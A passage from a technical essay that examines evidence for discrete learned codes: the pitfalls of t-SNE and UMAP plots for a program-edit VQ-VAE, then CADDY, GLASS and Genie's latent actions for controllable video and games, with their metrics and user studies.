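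The phrase "faster region" can also mislead, because "slow" and "fast" are relative to the pair. A program that takes two seconds is the fast one if its partner takes three seconds and the slow one if its partner takes one, so the same program could be a green dot in one pair and a blue dot in another.

A useful control would be to pair programs at random, regardless of whether they are similar or differ in speed. Each pair would get the code nearest to the difference between its two programs, and the plot would show the pairs assigned to code 8. If these pairs also move together, and just as tightly, the original pattern comes from the assignment rule.

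A better control would be to choose the pairs by edit instead of by code. For example, a researcher could search for pairs in which only the fast program uses Python's heap module, and plot their movements. If the heap pairs move in one direction and pairs with other edits move in other directions, the grouping comes from the encoder, because the assignment rule wasn't used to choose the pairs. Yin and colleagues did something close to this when they plotted edits of known types.

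Even then, the plot would only be evidence about how the model encodes existing edits. The dots are programs that contestants wrote, so they don't show what the decoder does when a user picks code 8.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections like these to confirm ideas as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. A plot supports an idea only if it would have looked different had the idea been wrong, and the plot of codes 8, 20 and 40 would probably have looked the same.

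### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

The second plot uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to show the programs' vectors in two dimensions. UMAP and an older method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), are designed to keep each point near its neighbours, whereas PCA finds directions in the data.

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. For two points x_i and x_j in the original space, it calculates

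$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The value p_{j|i} is close to zero unless x_j is one of the nearest points to x_i. t-SNE sets the width σ_i separately for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, which is the same measure that researchers use for the effective number of active codes. t-SNE then averages p_{j|i} and p_{i|j} and divides by the number of points to get one value P_ij for each pair.

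For the points y_i and y_j in the plot, it uses a different formula:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Finally, it moves the plotted points to reduce the KL divergence between P and Q, which is the sum of P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij) over all pairs.

This sum changes much more when the plot separates neighbours than when it puts distant points close together. If two points are close neighbours (P = 0.1) but too far apart in the plot (Q = 0.01), the pair adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If two points are far apart (P = 0.001) but too close in the plot (Q = 0.01), the pair changes the sum by only about 0.002. Minimising the sum, as t-SNE does, therefore favours keeping neighbours together over getting long distances right.

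UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours. It then arranges the points in the plot as if linked points attracted each other and all points repelled each other. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain that UMAP's clusters are tighter than t-SNE's because its attraction is stronger. *Reviewer #2* (2025) also traces the main difference between the methods to how they arrange the points rather than how they model the neighbours.

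In either kind of plot, the gap between two clusters is weak evidence of how far apart they are in the original data. The axes have no meaning, and movements that are parallel in the original space can point in different directions in the plot. Chen and colleagues were therefore right to use PCA to show how programs move. UMAP is better suited to showing which programs are close to each other.

### How large the distortions are

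t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to a simple property of the first formula. If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, the top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. The probabilities don't change, so neither does the plot.

Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. The actual distances are 1 and 3, so the clusters are well separated. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, or actual distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% further apart than points in the same cluster, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that any t-SNE plot showing clusters could also have come from data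 whose clusters are arbitrarily weak.

They demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells by building an "impostor" dataset that had much weaker clusters but produced a plot nearly indistinguishable from the original. UMAP's plot of the impostor also looked much the same, although the clusters changed position.

The distances between points have the same order in both datasets, so each point has the same nearest neighbours in both. A t-SNE plot can therefore show correctly which points are neighbours but badly misrepresent how much nearer they are than everything else. Two separate clusters of edit codes could be two clearly different edit types or two halves of a nearly even spread.

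Small changes to the data can also have large effects. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters correctly. When they added one point at the average of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the plot, because the new point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them towards it. The PCA plot hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, although several such points could change the shapes of its clusters.

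In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much these plots change real data, using datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the plot, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two sets are identical and 1 when they share nothing. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, only about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to each other, and the rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data.

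Chari and Pachter built an autoencoder that forces data into the shape of an elephant. It preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but rejected the conclusion, because both measures test distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% with two-dimensional PCA or the elephant. The cell types had come from clustering, which might have favoured methods that show clusters, so the team repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

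They also confirmed part of the criticism, finding that the plots kept fewer than 40% of a cell's exact neighbours from the full data. The two results are compatible, because a plot can replace most of a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type. I think Lause and colleagues make the stronger case on whether the plots are arbitrary. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and nobody should use them for quantitative analysis.

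PCA has the opposite weakness. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and a related method that tries to preserve all distances did best on distances overall. On a dataset of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, t-SNE and UMAP showed clear groups for topics such as video games and mathematics. The PCA plot did not, because its two directions captured only 6.6% of the variance. In two datasets of cells, they captured almost half. The share for program vectors could be anywhere in this range.

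These warnings have had limited effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that present tools for exploring data. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, cluster densities or the separation between known classes. Researchers often used them for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and in 44% of the papers they gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon, Park and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners, three of whom used UMAP partly because they worried reviewers would object to anything else.

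Experts still disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues base their view partly on a user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. When they plotted financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA mostly kept them apart. An unusual program edit might therefore be visible in one kind of plot but not in another.

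### Running times in the UMAP plot

Chen and colleagues coloured each program in their UMAP plot by its running time, from yellow for 0.01 seconds to green for 5 seconds. They report that dots of the same colour tend to cluster, but only locally. The plot has separate yellow and green patches, and the fast programs are not all on one side.

The patches are probably real, since UMAP is fairly good at keeping similar points together. The missing global pattern is harder to interpret, because the 128-dimensional vectors could contain a direction along which programs get steadily faster, and UMAP could still break it up. Predicting running time from the full vectors with a linear model would be a simple check.

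UMAP and t-SNE plots can also show trajectories that don't exist, which *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists among their known faults. A chain of dots that fades from green to yellow might look like a program getting faster in small steps but only be a side effect of how UMAP arranged the points.

Even if the patches are real, they may have little to do with efficient programming. Solutions to some Code Jam problems take much longer to run than solutions to others. Suppose most solutions to problem A run in 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and most solutions to problem B take 3 to 5 seconds. An encoder that grouped programs only by problem would produce a yellow patch for A and a green patch for B, even if it captured nothing about what makes a solution fast. This would also explain why the pattern is local, because there is no reason for all the quick problems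 to be on the same side of the plot.

Programs that solve the same problem often look alike even after renaming, so an encoder could easily group them by problem. Plotting the validation programs would not rule this out, because splitting the data by pair puts the same problems in both the training and validation sets. Colouring the plot by problem would show whether the patches match the problems. A stronger test would use only programs for one problem, preferably one left out of training, and check whether those close together have similar running times.

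The codes could also depend on which problem the programs solve, since the subtraction may not remove every trace of it. If most of the pairs assigned to code 8 solve the same two problems, the code might represent a trick for those problems instead of a general edit type. It would then look consistent in a sample of its own pairs but fail on programs for other problems. Counting how many problems each code's pairs come from would reveal this without a plot.

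### Finding hypotheses and failures

Projections are still useful. De Bodt and colleagues compare them to microscopes, which can reveal things a researcher wasn't looking for. In their own work, they have used plots to find clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples. They recommend trying several methods, colouring the points by information the method didn't use, and testing any pattern independently before believing it. Developers of the methods give similar advice, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns users never to accept insights from UMAP without checking them by experiment.

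Saravanan and Guzdial (2022), in *Pixel VQ-VAEs for Improved Pixel Art Representation*, trained a VQ-VAE on Pokémon sprites and considered t-SNE "not very useful" for analysing its codes. Each code describes a small patch, so its position in a plot reveals little about the whole picture. The Edit-VQVAE doesn't have this problem because it uses one code for a whole edit. A plot of its 64 code vectors would be very sparse, but a researcher could plot the differences between slow and fast programs before the codebook lookup, with thousands of points for each code.

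Such a plot could suggest flaws in the codes. If the points for one code form two clusters, the code may combine two edit types. If the points for two codes fall in the same cluster, the codes may make the same edit. If a cluster contains only solutions to one problem, its code may not work on other problems.

Someone can check each of these guesses by reading programs. For the code with two islands, a researcher could take twenty pairs from each island, mix them up and ask a programmer to sort them into two piles by kind of edit. If the piles don't match the islands, the split may be an artefact of the plot or reflect a difference unrelated to the edit, such as program length.

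## Discrete actions learned from tennis, game and robot videos

A code's effect is easier to check in video than in programs, because people can watch the result and a computer can measure how far something moved. Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues used both checks in *Playable Video Generation* (2021) to evaluate CADDY, a model that learns a small set of actions from unlabelled video. The user gives CADDY a starting frame and then picks an action for each new frame.

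CADDY was trained separately on three sets of videos. One has about 44,000 clips of a robot arm pushing objects. Another shows an AI player moving the platform in the Atari game Breakout. The third has about 900 clips from two tennis matches, cropped to the lower half of the court because CADDY is designed for scenes with only one agent.

The researchers chose the number of actions, K, in advance. They used three for Breakout, to match the game, and seven for the tennis and robot videos. For tennis, they expected the model to learn movement in four directions, standing still and hitting the ball, which left one spare action.

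### From two frames to an action

CADDY compares each frame with the next. For each of the two frames, a network outputs a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, which are vectors meant to hold the information relevant to the action. The model then works with the difference between the two embeddings:

$$d_t = e_{t+1} - e_t.$$

Subtracting one embedding from the other to get d_t is much like the Edit-VQVAE's subtraction of a slow program from a fast one. If the embeddings are independent, d_t is also Gaussian, with a mean equal to the difference between their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

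A single-layer classifier takes a random draw of d_t and gives each of the K actions a probability. The Gumbel-softmax method then samples an action from these probabilities in a softened form that lets gradients pass through the choice, so early in training the result can be a blend of several actions. Menapace and colleagues gradually reduced the blending over the first 20,000 steps, because forcing the choice of a single action from the start made training difficult.

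CADDY closely resembles a VQ-VAE but is not one, because it picks an action with a classifier instead of looking up the nearest code. It also keeps a centroid c_k for each action, a running average of the differences that received that label, but it uses the centroids for something other than picking the action.

### How far left

A label such as "left" leaves out how far the player moved. If the decoder received only the label, it would have to guess the distance, and training would penalise it for guessing wrong. CADDY therefore also gives the decoder a continuous vector, called the action variability embedding:

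$$v_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t^k\,(d_t - c_k),$$

where p_t^k is the probability of action k. When one action has nearly all the probability, v_t is just the difference minus that action's centroid. A VQ-VAE discards this remainder.

Suppose d_t is a single number, and the centroids are −4 for "left" and 4 for "right". A long step left, with a difference of −6, and a short step right, with a difference of 2, both have a remainder of −2, so the decoder needs the label to tell them apart.

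When a person plays, there is no next frame to compare with the current one, so CADDY sets the remainder, v_t, to zero. Pressing "left" then produces a typical step left. The user can't normally choose the distance, although v_t does seem to represent it. When Menapace and colleagues set v_t to values between two centroids, the tennis player ended up between the positions that the two actions produced.

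The remainder can end up carrying the information meant for the label. Suppose d_t has two components, and the network arranges its embeddings so that steps left leave remainders of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), while steps right leave (0, 1) or (0, −1). The decoder can then distinguish left from right without the label. Reconstruction works well in training, but a user who presses a button supplies only the label, which the decoder has learned to ignore. This is a form of posterior collapse that affects only the discrete part of the code.

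### Keeping every action in use

To make the labels matter, CADDY runs its own output back through the action network. The network labels the change between two real frames and the change between the two reconstructed frames, and training rewards mutual information between the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

P_ij is the probability that the real change gets label i and the reconstructed change gets label j, averaged over a batch of examples. P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each label separately. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, although the text makes clear that training maximises the mutual information.)

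If every change gets the same label, the mutual information is zero. With seven labels, it reaches its maximum of ln 7, or about 1.95, when the network uses all seven equally often and always recovers the original label from the reconstruction. The loss therefore discourages both unused labels and labels that have no visible effect.

However, some actions are more common than others, so a model whose training favours even use of seven labels might split a frequent movement in two and merge two rare ones. In early experiments, extra labels didn't harm training, but the model used them for variations on the same action. The loss also can't rule out a label that changes meaning with the scene, because the same network labels both the real and the reconstructed video and could make the same switch in both.

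### Comparing labels with movement

Menapace and colleagues introduced two measures of whether the labels correspond to movement. Both use Δ, the displacement of a reference point between two frames. The reference point is the centre of the tennis player, the centre of the Breakout platform or the position of the robot arm.

Δ-MSE measures how well the label predicts the displacement Δ. It is the mean squared error from predicting each label's average displacement, divided by the overall variance of Δ. A score of 0% means that the label determines the displacement exactly, and 100% means that the label does not help predict it. Δ-Acc is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the displacement.

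Suppose a player moves by −5 and −3 in two frames labelled A, and by 3 and 5 in two frames labelled B. The variance of the four displacements is 17. Predicting −4 for A and 4 for B gives a mean squared error of 1, so Δ-MSE is 1/17, or about 6%. A classifier can perfectly predict the label from the sign of the displacement, so Δ-Acc is 100%.

For each measure, the table compares CADDY with the best result from existing video models that the researchers adapted to the task. It leaves out one model that gave every robot frame the same label. That model had a perfect Δ-Acc because the label was always easy to guess, but the label was useless.

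| Videos | K | Δ-MSE, CADDY | Δ-MSE, best baseline | Δ-Acc, CADDY | Δ-Acc, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 7 | 54.8% | 80.9% | 69.0% | 44.8% |
| Breakout | 3 | 82.7% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 85.6% |
| Tennis | 7 | 72.2% | 101% | 45.5% | 33.1% |

CADDY's labels match movement better than the baselines' labels on all three datasets, but they leave much of the movement unexplained. In tennis, knowing the label removes only 28% of the variance in displacement. Some of the remaining variance is expected, because players take both long and short steps to the left. The Breakout result is more surprising, because accuracy is above 90% but Δ-MSE is 82.7%. Squared error gives large movements extra weight, so a few big jumps of the platform might explain the high Δ-MSE.

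One baseline, SAVP+, first learned to predict video and then sorted its latent vectors into seven groups with k-means. On the robot videos it beat CADDY on all three measures of video quality, but its actions were less meaningful, with a Δ-MSE of 82.0%.

The researchers also tested CADDY on the robot videos with parts removed. With Gumbel-softmax alone, Δ-Acc was 37.9%. Adding the remainder without the mutual-information loss lowered it to 27.6%, because the remainder carried complete information about the next frame. Adding the loss without the remainder lowered it from 37.9% to 24.1%, because training favoured the loss over reconstruction. Adding both raised it to 69.0%. Splitting a change into a label and a remainder can therefore work, but only if something forces the model to use the label.

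### What viewers saw in the tennis clips

Δ-MSE and Δ-Acc mostly test how the network labels existing movement. On the robot videos, for example, the displacement comes from the recorded position of the real arm. But a user needs a label that produces the right movement in a new video.

Menapace and colleagues tested this on tennis. They generated seven clips from each of 23 random frames, one for each action, by repeatedly selecting that action. This is a code swap, since the clips from one frame differ only in the chosen action. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then described each clip as left, right, forward, backward, hitting the ball, staying or "other". Each action received 230 votes, or ten per clip.

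| Action | Most common answer | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 50% | Forward, 24% |
| 2 | Forward, 91% | Left, 3% |
| 3 | Backward, 63% | Left, 26% |
| 4 | Right, 93% | Backward, 2% |
| 5 | Left, 61% | Stay, 14% |
| 6 | Stay, 43% | Left, 30% |
| 7 | Left, 94% | Forward, 3% |

Actions 2, 4 and 7 are clear successes, because people gave each one the same name more than 90% of the time, from 23 starting frames. Actions 3 and 5 are less reliable, and 1 and 6 are poor. The seven actions have only five names between them, because two mostly mean "right" and two mostly mean "left".

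Menapace and colleagues describe actions 1 and 5 as hitting the ball, but action 1 received no votes for "hit" and action 5 received only seven. They checked the clips and report that the player does swing, but that the arm movement is hard to spot and usually happens while the player is moving. They attribute most of the disagreement to such cases. This may explain the votes on actions 1 and 5, but not why viewers split between "stay" and "left" on action 6.

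The study summarises agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here P is how often two votes agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each answer is overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. CADDY scored 0.469, the best baseline scored 0.072, and the other three baselines were close to zero.

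The published vote counts give exactly 0.469 if we pool all 230 votes for each action. Two votes for the same action then agree 58% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. Most of these pairs come from clips with different starting frames, so the score depends on both whether viewers agree and whether the action is consistent, and it can't separate the two.

This is much stronger evidence than the plots and sample edits for the Edit-VQVAE, because it tests every action on many inputs and uses viewers who did not build the model. But the viewers chose from a fixed list of names, and all the clips came from the same two matches.

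### Pressing a button

A Δ-Acc of 45.5% means that a simple classifier, given how far a player moved, predicts CADDY's label correctly 45.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time if the seven labels were equally common. The score doesn't measure how often a button works, and some of the classifier's mistakes would hardly matter to a user, such as confusing the two labels that both mean "right".

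The votes are a better guide. Someone who holds down button 7 can expect the tennis player to run left, while button 6 might make the player stand still or drift. The effect of a single press is less certain, because every clip in the study repeated one action. The tennis test videos have five frames per second, so one press lasts a fifth of a second. The user can correct small errors with the next press, but an unpredictable button would be frustrating in a game.

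*Playable Environments* (Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2022) is a later 3D version of the model that lets the user control both tennis players and the camera. It scored considerably better on the original tennis videos, with a Δ-Acc of 68.1% and a Δ-MSE of 32.8%. Its labels therefore account for about two-thirds of the variance in movement, compared with just over a quarter for the earlier model.

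Part of the improvement comes from giving the model more information about what an action should be. Its action network receives only the players' positions, and its training loss includes a version of Δ-MSE, one of the metrics used to evaluate it. The model also expresses movement relative to the camera, so that "left" means left on the screen. In a separate experiment on Minecraft videos, this change alone raised Δ-Acc from 33.9% to 76.0%, and adding the Δ-MSE loss then raised it only to 80.0%.

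These choices also limit what the user can do. Menapace and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make a player swing the racket, because a swing changes the player's pose but not necessarily their position.

They ran a second user study on a larger collection of 43 matches, with 26 starting frames and three votes per clip. Kappa was 0.444 for the new model and 0.353 for an adapted version of CADDY. Training another version of CADDY with the Δ-MSE loss raised its Δ-Acc from 57.5% to 73.5%, but its kappa was only 0.170, and viewers chose "other" for about a quarter of the clips. The player was missing from its reconstructed videos in 60% of the cases where the original showed one. The encoder sorted movements well, but the model couldn't reliably render them, so a high Δ-Acc doesn't by itself show that the learned actions work as controls.

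### Walking in place and other controls

Subtracting embeddings has a weakness with repeated movements. If someone walks in place and returns to the same pose after four frames, the four differences add up to zero, so they can't all point in the same direction. A single-layer classifier that labelled all four "walk" would also have to label their average "walk", but that average is zero, which is the difference for standing still.

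*Controllable Video Generation through Global and Local Motion Dynamics* (Davtyan and Favaro, 2022) addressed this by transforming the second frame's features according to the first before subtracting. Its model, GLASS, also replaces CADDY's classifier with a true codebook. GLASS handles movement across the screen as a continuous shift and uses the codes for other changes, such as turning or swinging a sword.

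GLASS's codes were tested on animated cartoon characters with nine known actions, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when codes and actions are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. GLASS scored 0.39, compared with 0.14 using a plain difference and 0.00 using Gumbel-softmax. These results support the change to the subtraction, but they aren't a fair test of CADDY's classifier, because GLASS lacks the mutual-information loss that CADDY needed. A score of 0.39 is still only a moderate match. With six codes, the number that worked best, GLASS learned codes for turning in three directions, spellcasting and slashing, but no separate code for walking.

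*PlaySlot* (2025) also combines a codebook with a continuous remainder, and in Genie, by Bruce and colleagues, the player picks an integer that selects a code from a codebook. By contrast, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Layered Controllable Video Generation*, criticise CADDY for its small set of actions and let the user drag the outline of a moving object instead. When they reconstructed the tennis videos this way, the player was on average 4.3 pixels from the correct position, compared with 8.85 for CADDY. Users don't need to learn what seven actions mean, but they have to give more detailed instructions.

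Continuous codes are sometimes easier to interpret. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) compares both kinds in a simple grid game with a handful of real actions. The discrete version had 200 codes and formed only soft clusters, while the continuous version trained faster and had a loss about a hundred times lower. The continuous codes seemed to represent the character's position and the direction it faced. These are easy to name, but they describe the character's state rather than its actions, so they are not edit types.

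*Promptable Game Models* (2023) names tennis actions using text descriptions that people wrote for each player in every frame, over 1.12 million frames in all. Actions therefore have names from the start, even those that are hard to detect from position alone, but the method loses CADDY's main advantage of not needing labelled videos.

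## Eight latent actions in Genie's generated games

Menapace and colleagues trained a separate CADDY model for each set of videos, so its tennis labels only had to work for tennis. Genie, from Google DeepMind, has one set of codes that must work in every new game it generates. A user gives it a picture, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, and it generates a playable platform game, in which a character runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level. The user picks one of eight codes for each new frame.

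Bruce and colleagues trained Genie on 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours, of people playing hundreds of platform games. They had no record of which buttons the players pressed. They selected the clips from an initial 55 million, using a small classifier to remove poor ones, such as those showing menus or streamers' faces.

### Passing a change through eight codes

Genie learns its codes with a VQ-VAE called the latent action model. A latent action is an edit code that a network infers from video without action labels. The encoder E receives all the frames so far and the next frame, and the lookup replaces its output with the nearest of eight codes. The decoder D receives the earlier frames and the codes, and predicts the next frame:

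$$a_t = \mathrm{lookup}\big(E(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1})\big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(x_1, \dots, x_t;\; a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

The decoder can predict from the earlier frames that a sliding platform will probably keep sliding, but not whether a character at the edge of a cliff will jump, step back or wait. The code is therefore most useful for encoding the player's choices, although other unpredictable changes could use up codes too.

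Genie leaves out the earlier systems' subtraction step, their continuous remainder for details such as distance, and their loss that rewards even use of the codes. Chen and colleagues could not train their program-edit model without subtraction, but Genie, a much larger model trained on video, shows that subtraction isn't always necessary.

Genie represents pictures with a set of codes that is separate from the eight action codes and that the player never chooses. A second VQ-VAE, the video tokenizer, compresses the frames with a codebook of 1,024 codes, using roughly one code for each patch of 4 by 4 pixels. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels has about 900 patches, so at 10 bits per code, its codes can carry about 9,000 bits, compared with 3 bits for an action.

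The dynamics model has about 10 billion of Genie's 11 billion parameters. It predicts the picture codes for the next frame from the action codes and the picture codes for past frames, and the tokenizer then turns the predicted codes into an image. During training, the action codes come from the latent action model. That model's encoder needs the next frame as input, which doesn't exist yet during play, so Genie keeps only the model's codebook. The player picks an integer from 0 to 7, and Genie looks up the corresponding vector in the codebook.

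The codes therefore get their meaning from one decoder and then control a different network, the dynamics model. Training prevents the dynamics model's errors from changing the codes, so the model has to learn to use them as they are.

Bruce and colleagues chose eight codes to make Genie's games playable by people and easier to control. Using more codes brought some benefit but made Genie harder for both people and AI agents to play. With 64 codes, for example, the encoder could give short and long jumps different codes, which would help the decoder but leave the player with 64 buttons. Eight is therefore a compromise, and we can't infer from it how many kinds of action the videos contain.

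### Measuring whether the codes matter

To measure controllability, Bruce and colleagues introduced a score based on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely one image matches another. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x, \hat{x}) = -10 \log_{10} \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

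The test generates the same stretch of video twice. The first version, x̂_t, uses the codes that the latent action model inferred from the real video. The second, x̂′_t, uses random codes. The score is the difference in how well they match the real frame x_t:

$$\Delta_t \mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t).$$

Bruce and colleagues report the score at t = 4. Suppose frames generated with the inferred codes have a mean squared error of 0.001 and frames generated with random codes have 0.002. The PSNRs are 30 and about 27, so the score, which is the difference between them, is about 3. If the codes had no effect on the dynamics model's output, the two errors would be about the same and the score would be close to zero.

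They used this score to decide whether the latent action model should receive the original pixels or the tokenizer's compressed version of each frame. The table also gives the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when generated videos resemble real ones more closely.

| Videos | Input to the latent action model | FVD | Δ_t PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Tokens | 38.8 | 1.33 |
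| Platform games | Pixels | 40.1 | 1.91 |
| Robot arms | Tokens | 257.8 | 1.65 |
| Robot arms | Pixels | 136.4 | 2.07 |

Pixels gave better control on both datasets. At a score of 1.91, random codes typically raised the squared error by about 55%, compared with 36% at a score of 1.33. Bruce and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer loses some information about movement. On platform games, the token version produced slightly better video even though its codes had less effect.

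Δ_t PSNR measures how much the codes affect the generated frames, but not whether each code means the same thing in every game. Two codes could swap meanings in some games without changing the model's reconstructions, so the PSNR with inferred codes would stay the same. If the random codes are all equally likely, the PSNR with random codes would also stay the same on average, because a random code would still produce "left" just as often.

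The score also depends on the game. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) built GenieRedux, an open version of Genie, and GenieRedux-G, a variant that receives the game's true actions instead of learned codes. After further training on each of three games, GenieRedux-G scored 1.55 on *Smurfs* and 1.47 on *Adventure Island II*, but only 0.57 on *Super Mario Bros*, although the actions had the same names in all three. *Super Mario Bros* has a small character and a plain background, so a wrong action probably changes fewer pixels. For the same reason, Genie's higher score on robot videos doesn't mean that its robot codes are better than its game codes.

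### Buttons on a new controller

Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that a new player won't know what each code does. But they found that the codes kept the same meaning across different inputs, and they compare learning them to learning the buttons on a new controller. That comparison depends on the codes being consistent. If they are, the lack of names is only a small inconvenience, because a player can try all eight codes in a few seconds of game time.

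The Genie researchers illustrate this by swapping codes. For platform games, they repeated the same code five times from each of four starting frames. They describe the four codes shown as left, right, jump and no action. They did the same with a separate model they had trained on videos of robot arms. From three starting frames, one code moved the arm down, another moved it up and a third moved it left.

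These examples are better evidence than the sample edits for the Edit-VQVAE, because they show the same code applied to several inputs. The names are also natural, but the examples cover only four of the eight game codes and three of the robot codes. Some of the other codes might duplicate these, as happened with CADDY's two labels for "left", or do different things in different scenes. Bruce and colleagues also chose the examples and named the codes themselves, whereas Menapace and colleagues showed viewers every action from 23 starting frames.

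The starting frames for the platform-game swaps came from the same collection of videos that the team had built for training. The team also started Genie from sketches, photographs and computer-generated images, which look quite different from those videos. Repeating a code four times produced clear character movement in these examples, but this doesn't show that the code moved the character the same way as in an ordinary game.

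A single starting picture can also be ambiguous, since it doesn't show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling. Savov and colleagues found that in such frames their model sometimes drew traces of both movements or ignored the action, even though it had been given the true action, but it often recovered within a few steps. A code that seems unreliable in one of these frames may therefore still have a consistent meaning.

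### Translating the codes into CoinRun's real actions

The strongest evidence comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must reach a coin at the far right of the level. Its levels are generated automatically, so researchers can test an AI player on levels that were not used to train it. Bruce and colleagues say that Genie's training data almost certainly did not include the game.

Genie's developers started with recordings of an expert AI player but hid its actions. Genie's latent action model, now kept fixed, assigned one of its eight codes to each change between frames. The developers then trained a new player to predict, from the game's frames, which code the expert's next move would receive.

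This player chose codes, but CoinRun accepts only real actions. To translate codes into actions, Bruce and colleagues took a small number of expert moves whose real actions they knew. For each code, they listed the real actions that had occurred with it. Whenever the player chose a code, they drew an action at random from that code's list and sent it to the game.

With only 200 of these labelled moves, the player solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's real actions, in both the easy and hard settings.

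The translation works only if each code has a consistent meaning across levels. With 200 moves and eight codes, each list has 25 entries on average. Suppose the list for code 3 contains "right" 23 times and "jump" twice. The player will then move right 92% of the time when it chooses code 3. If code 3 instead meant "right" in half of the levels and "jump" in the other half, its list would be a roughly even mix. The player would often jump when it should move right, and the translation couldn't correct this because the list doesn't depend on what is on the screen.

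CoinRun is a better test than the displayed examples or Δ_t PSNR. An inconsistent code would have lowered the score, which depended on whether the player finished the level rather than on how someone described a clip. Bruce and colleagues also tested 100 levels of a new game and averaged the results over five runs.

All 200 labelled moves in the test came from CoinRun, so a code could mean "right" there and "left" in another game without affecting the result. Several codes could also stand for the same action without affecting it, because their lists would look alike. Because the coin is always to the right, a player can do well with "right" and "jump" even if the code for "left" is unreliable.

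A few mistranslated codes might not lower the score either. Bruce and colleagues found that the player trained on real actions did better when it took a random action 10% of the time, perhaps because random moves can free a character that is stuck.

The test also didn't use Genie's dynamics model. It shows that the latent action model labels existing movement consistently in CoinRun, but a user needs a code to produce the right movement in a generated game. The evidence for that comes from only a few code swaps.

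### GenieRedux and its seven codes

Researchers outside Google DeepMind can't fill these gaps by testing Genie themselves, because Bruce and colleagues did not release the trained model or its data. But they described a smaller version with six codes that others could train on CoinRun in under a week on a single chip. They report that this version learned consistent actions resembling those of the real game, but they give no score for this.

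Savov and colleagues followed this recipe with GenieRedux, using 10,000 episodes of random play. They report that its codes matched all seven of CoinRun's actions. This supports the original result, because a different team got usable codes from its own implementation. But they set the number of codes to seven in advance, so the model didn't learn how many actions the game has. They show the match with examples and don't report how often each code produced its action.

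They also measured how much using learned codes reduces prediction quality. The table gives the PSNR of predicted frames for GenieRedux, which infers its codes, and GenieRedux-G, which receives the true actions. The skilled player was an AI agent trained to do well at CoinRun.

| Training videos | Test videos | Learned codes | True actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Random play | 25.51 | 33.41 |
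| Random play | Skilled play | 23.82 | 31.66 |
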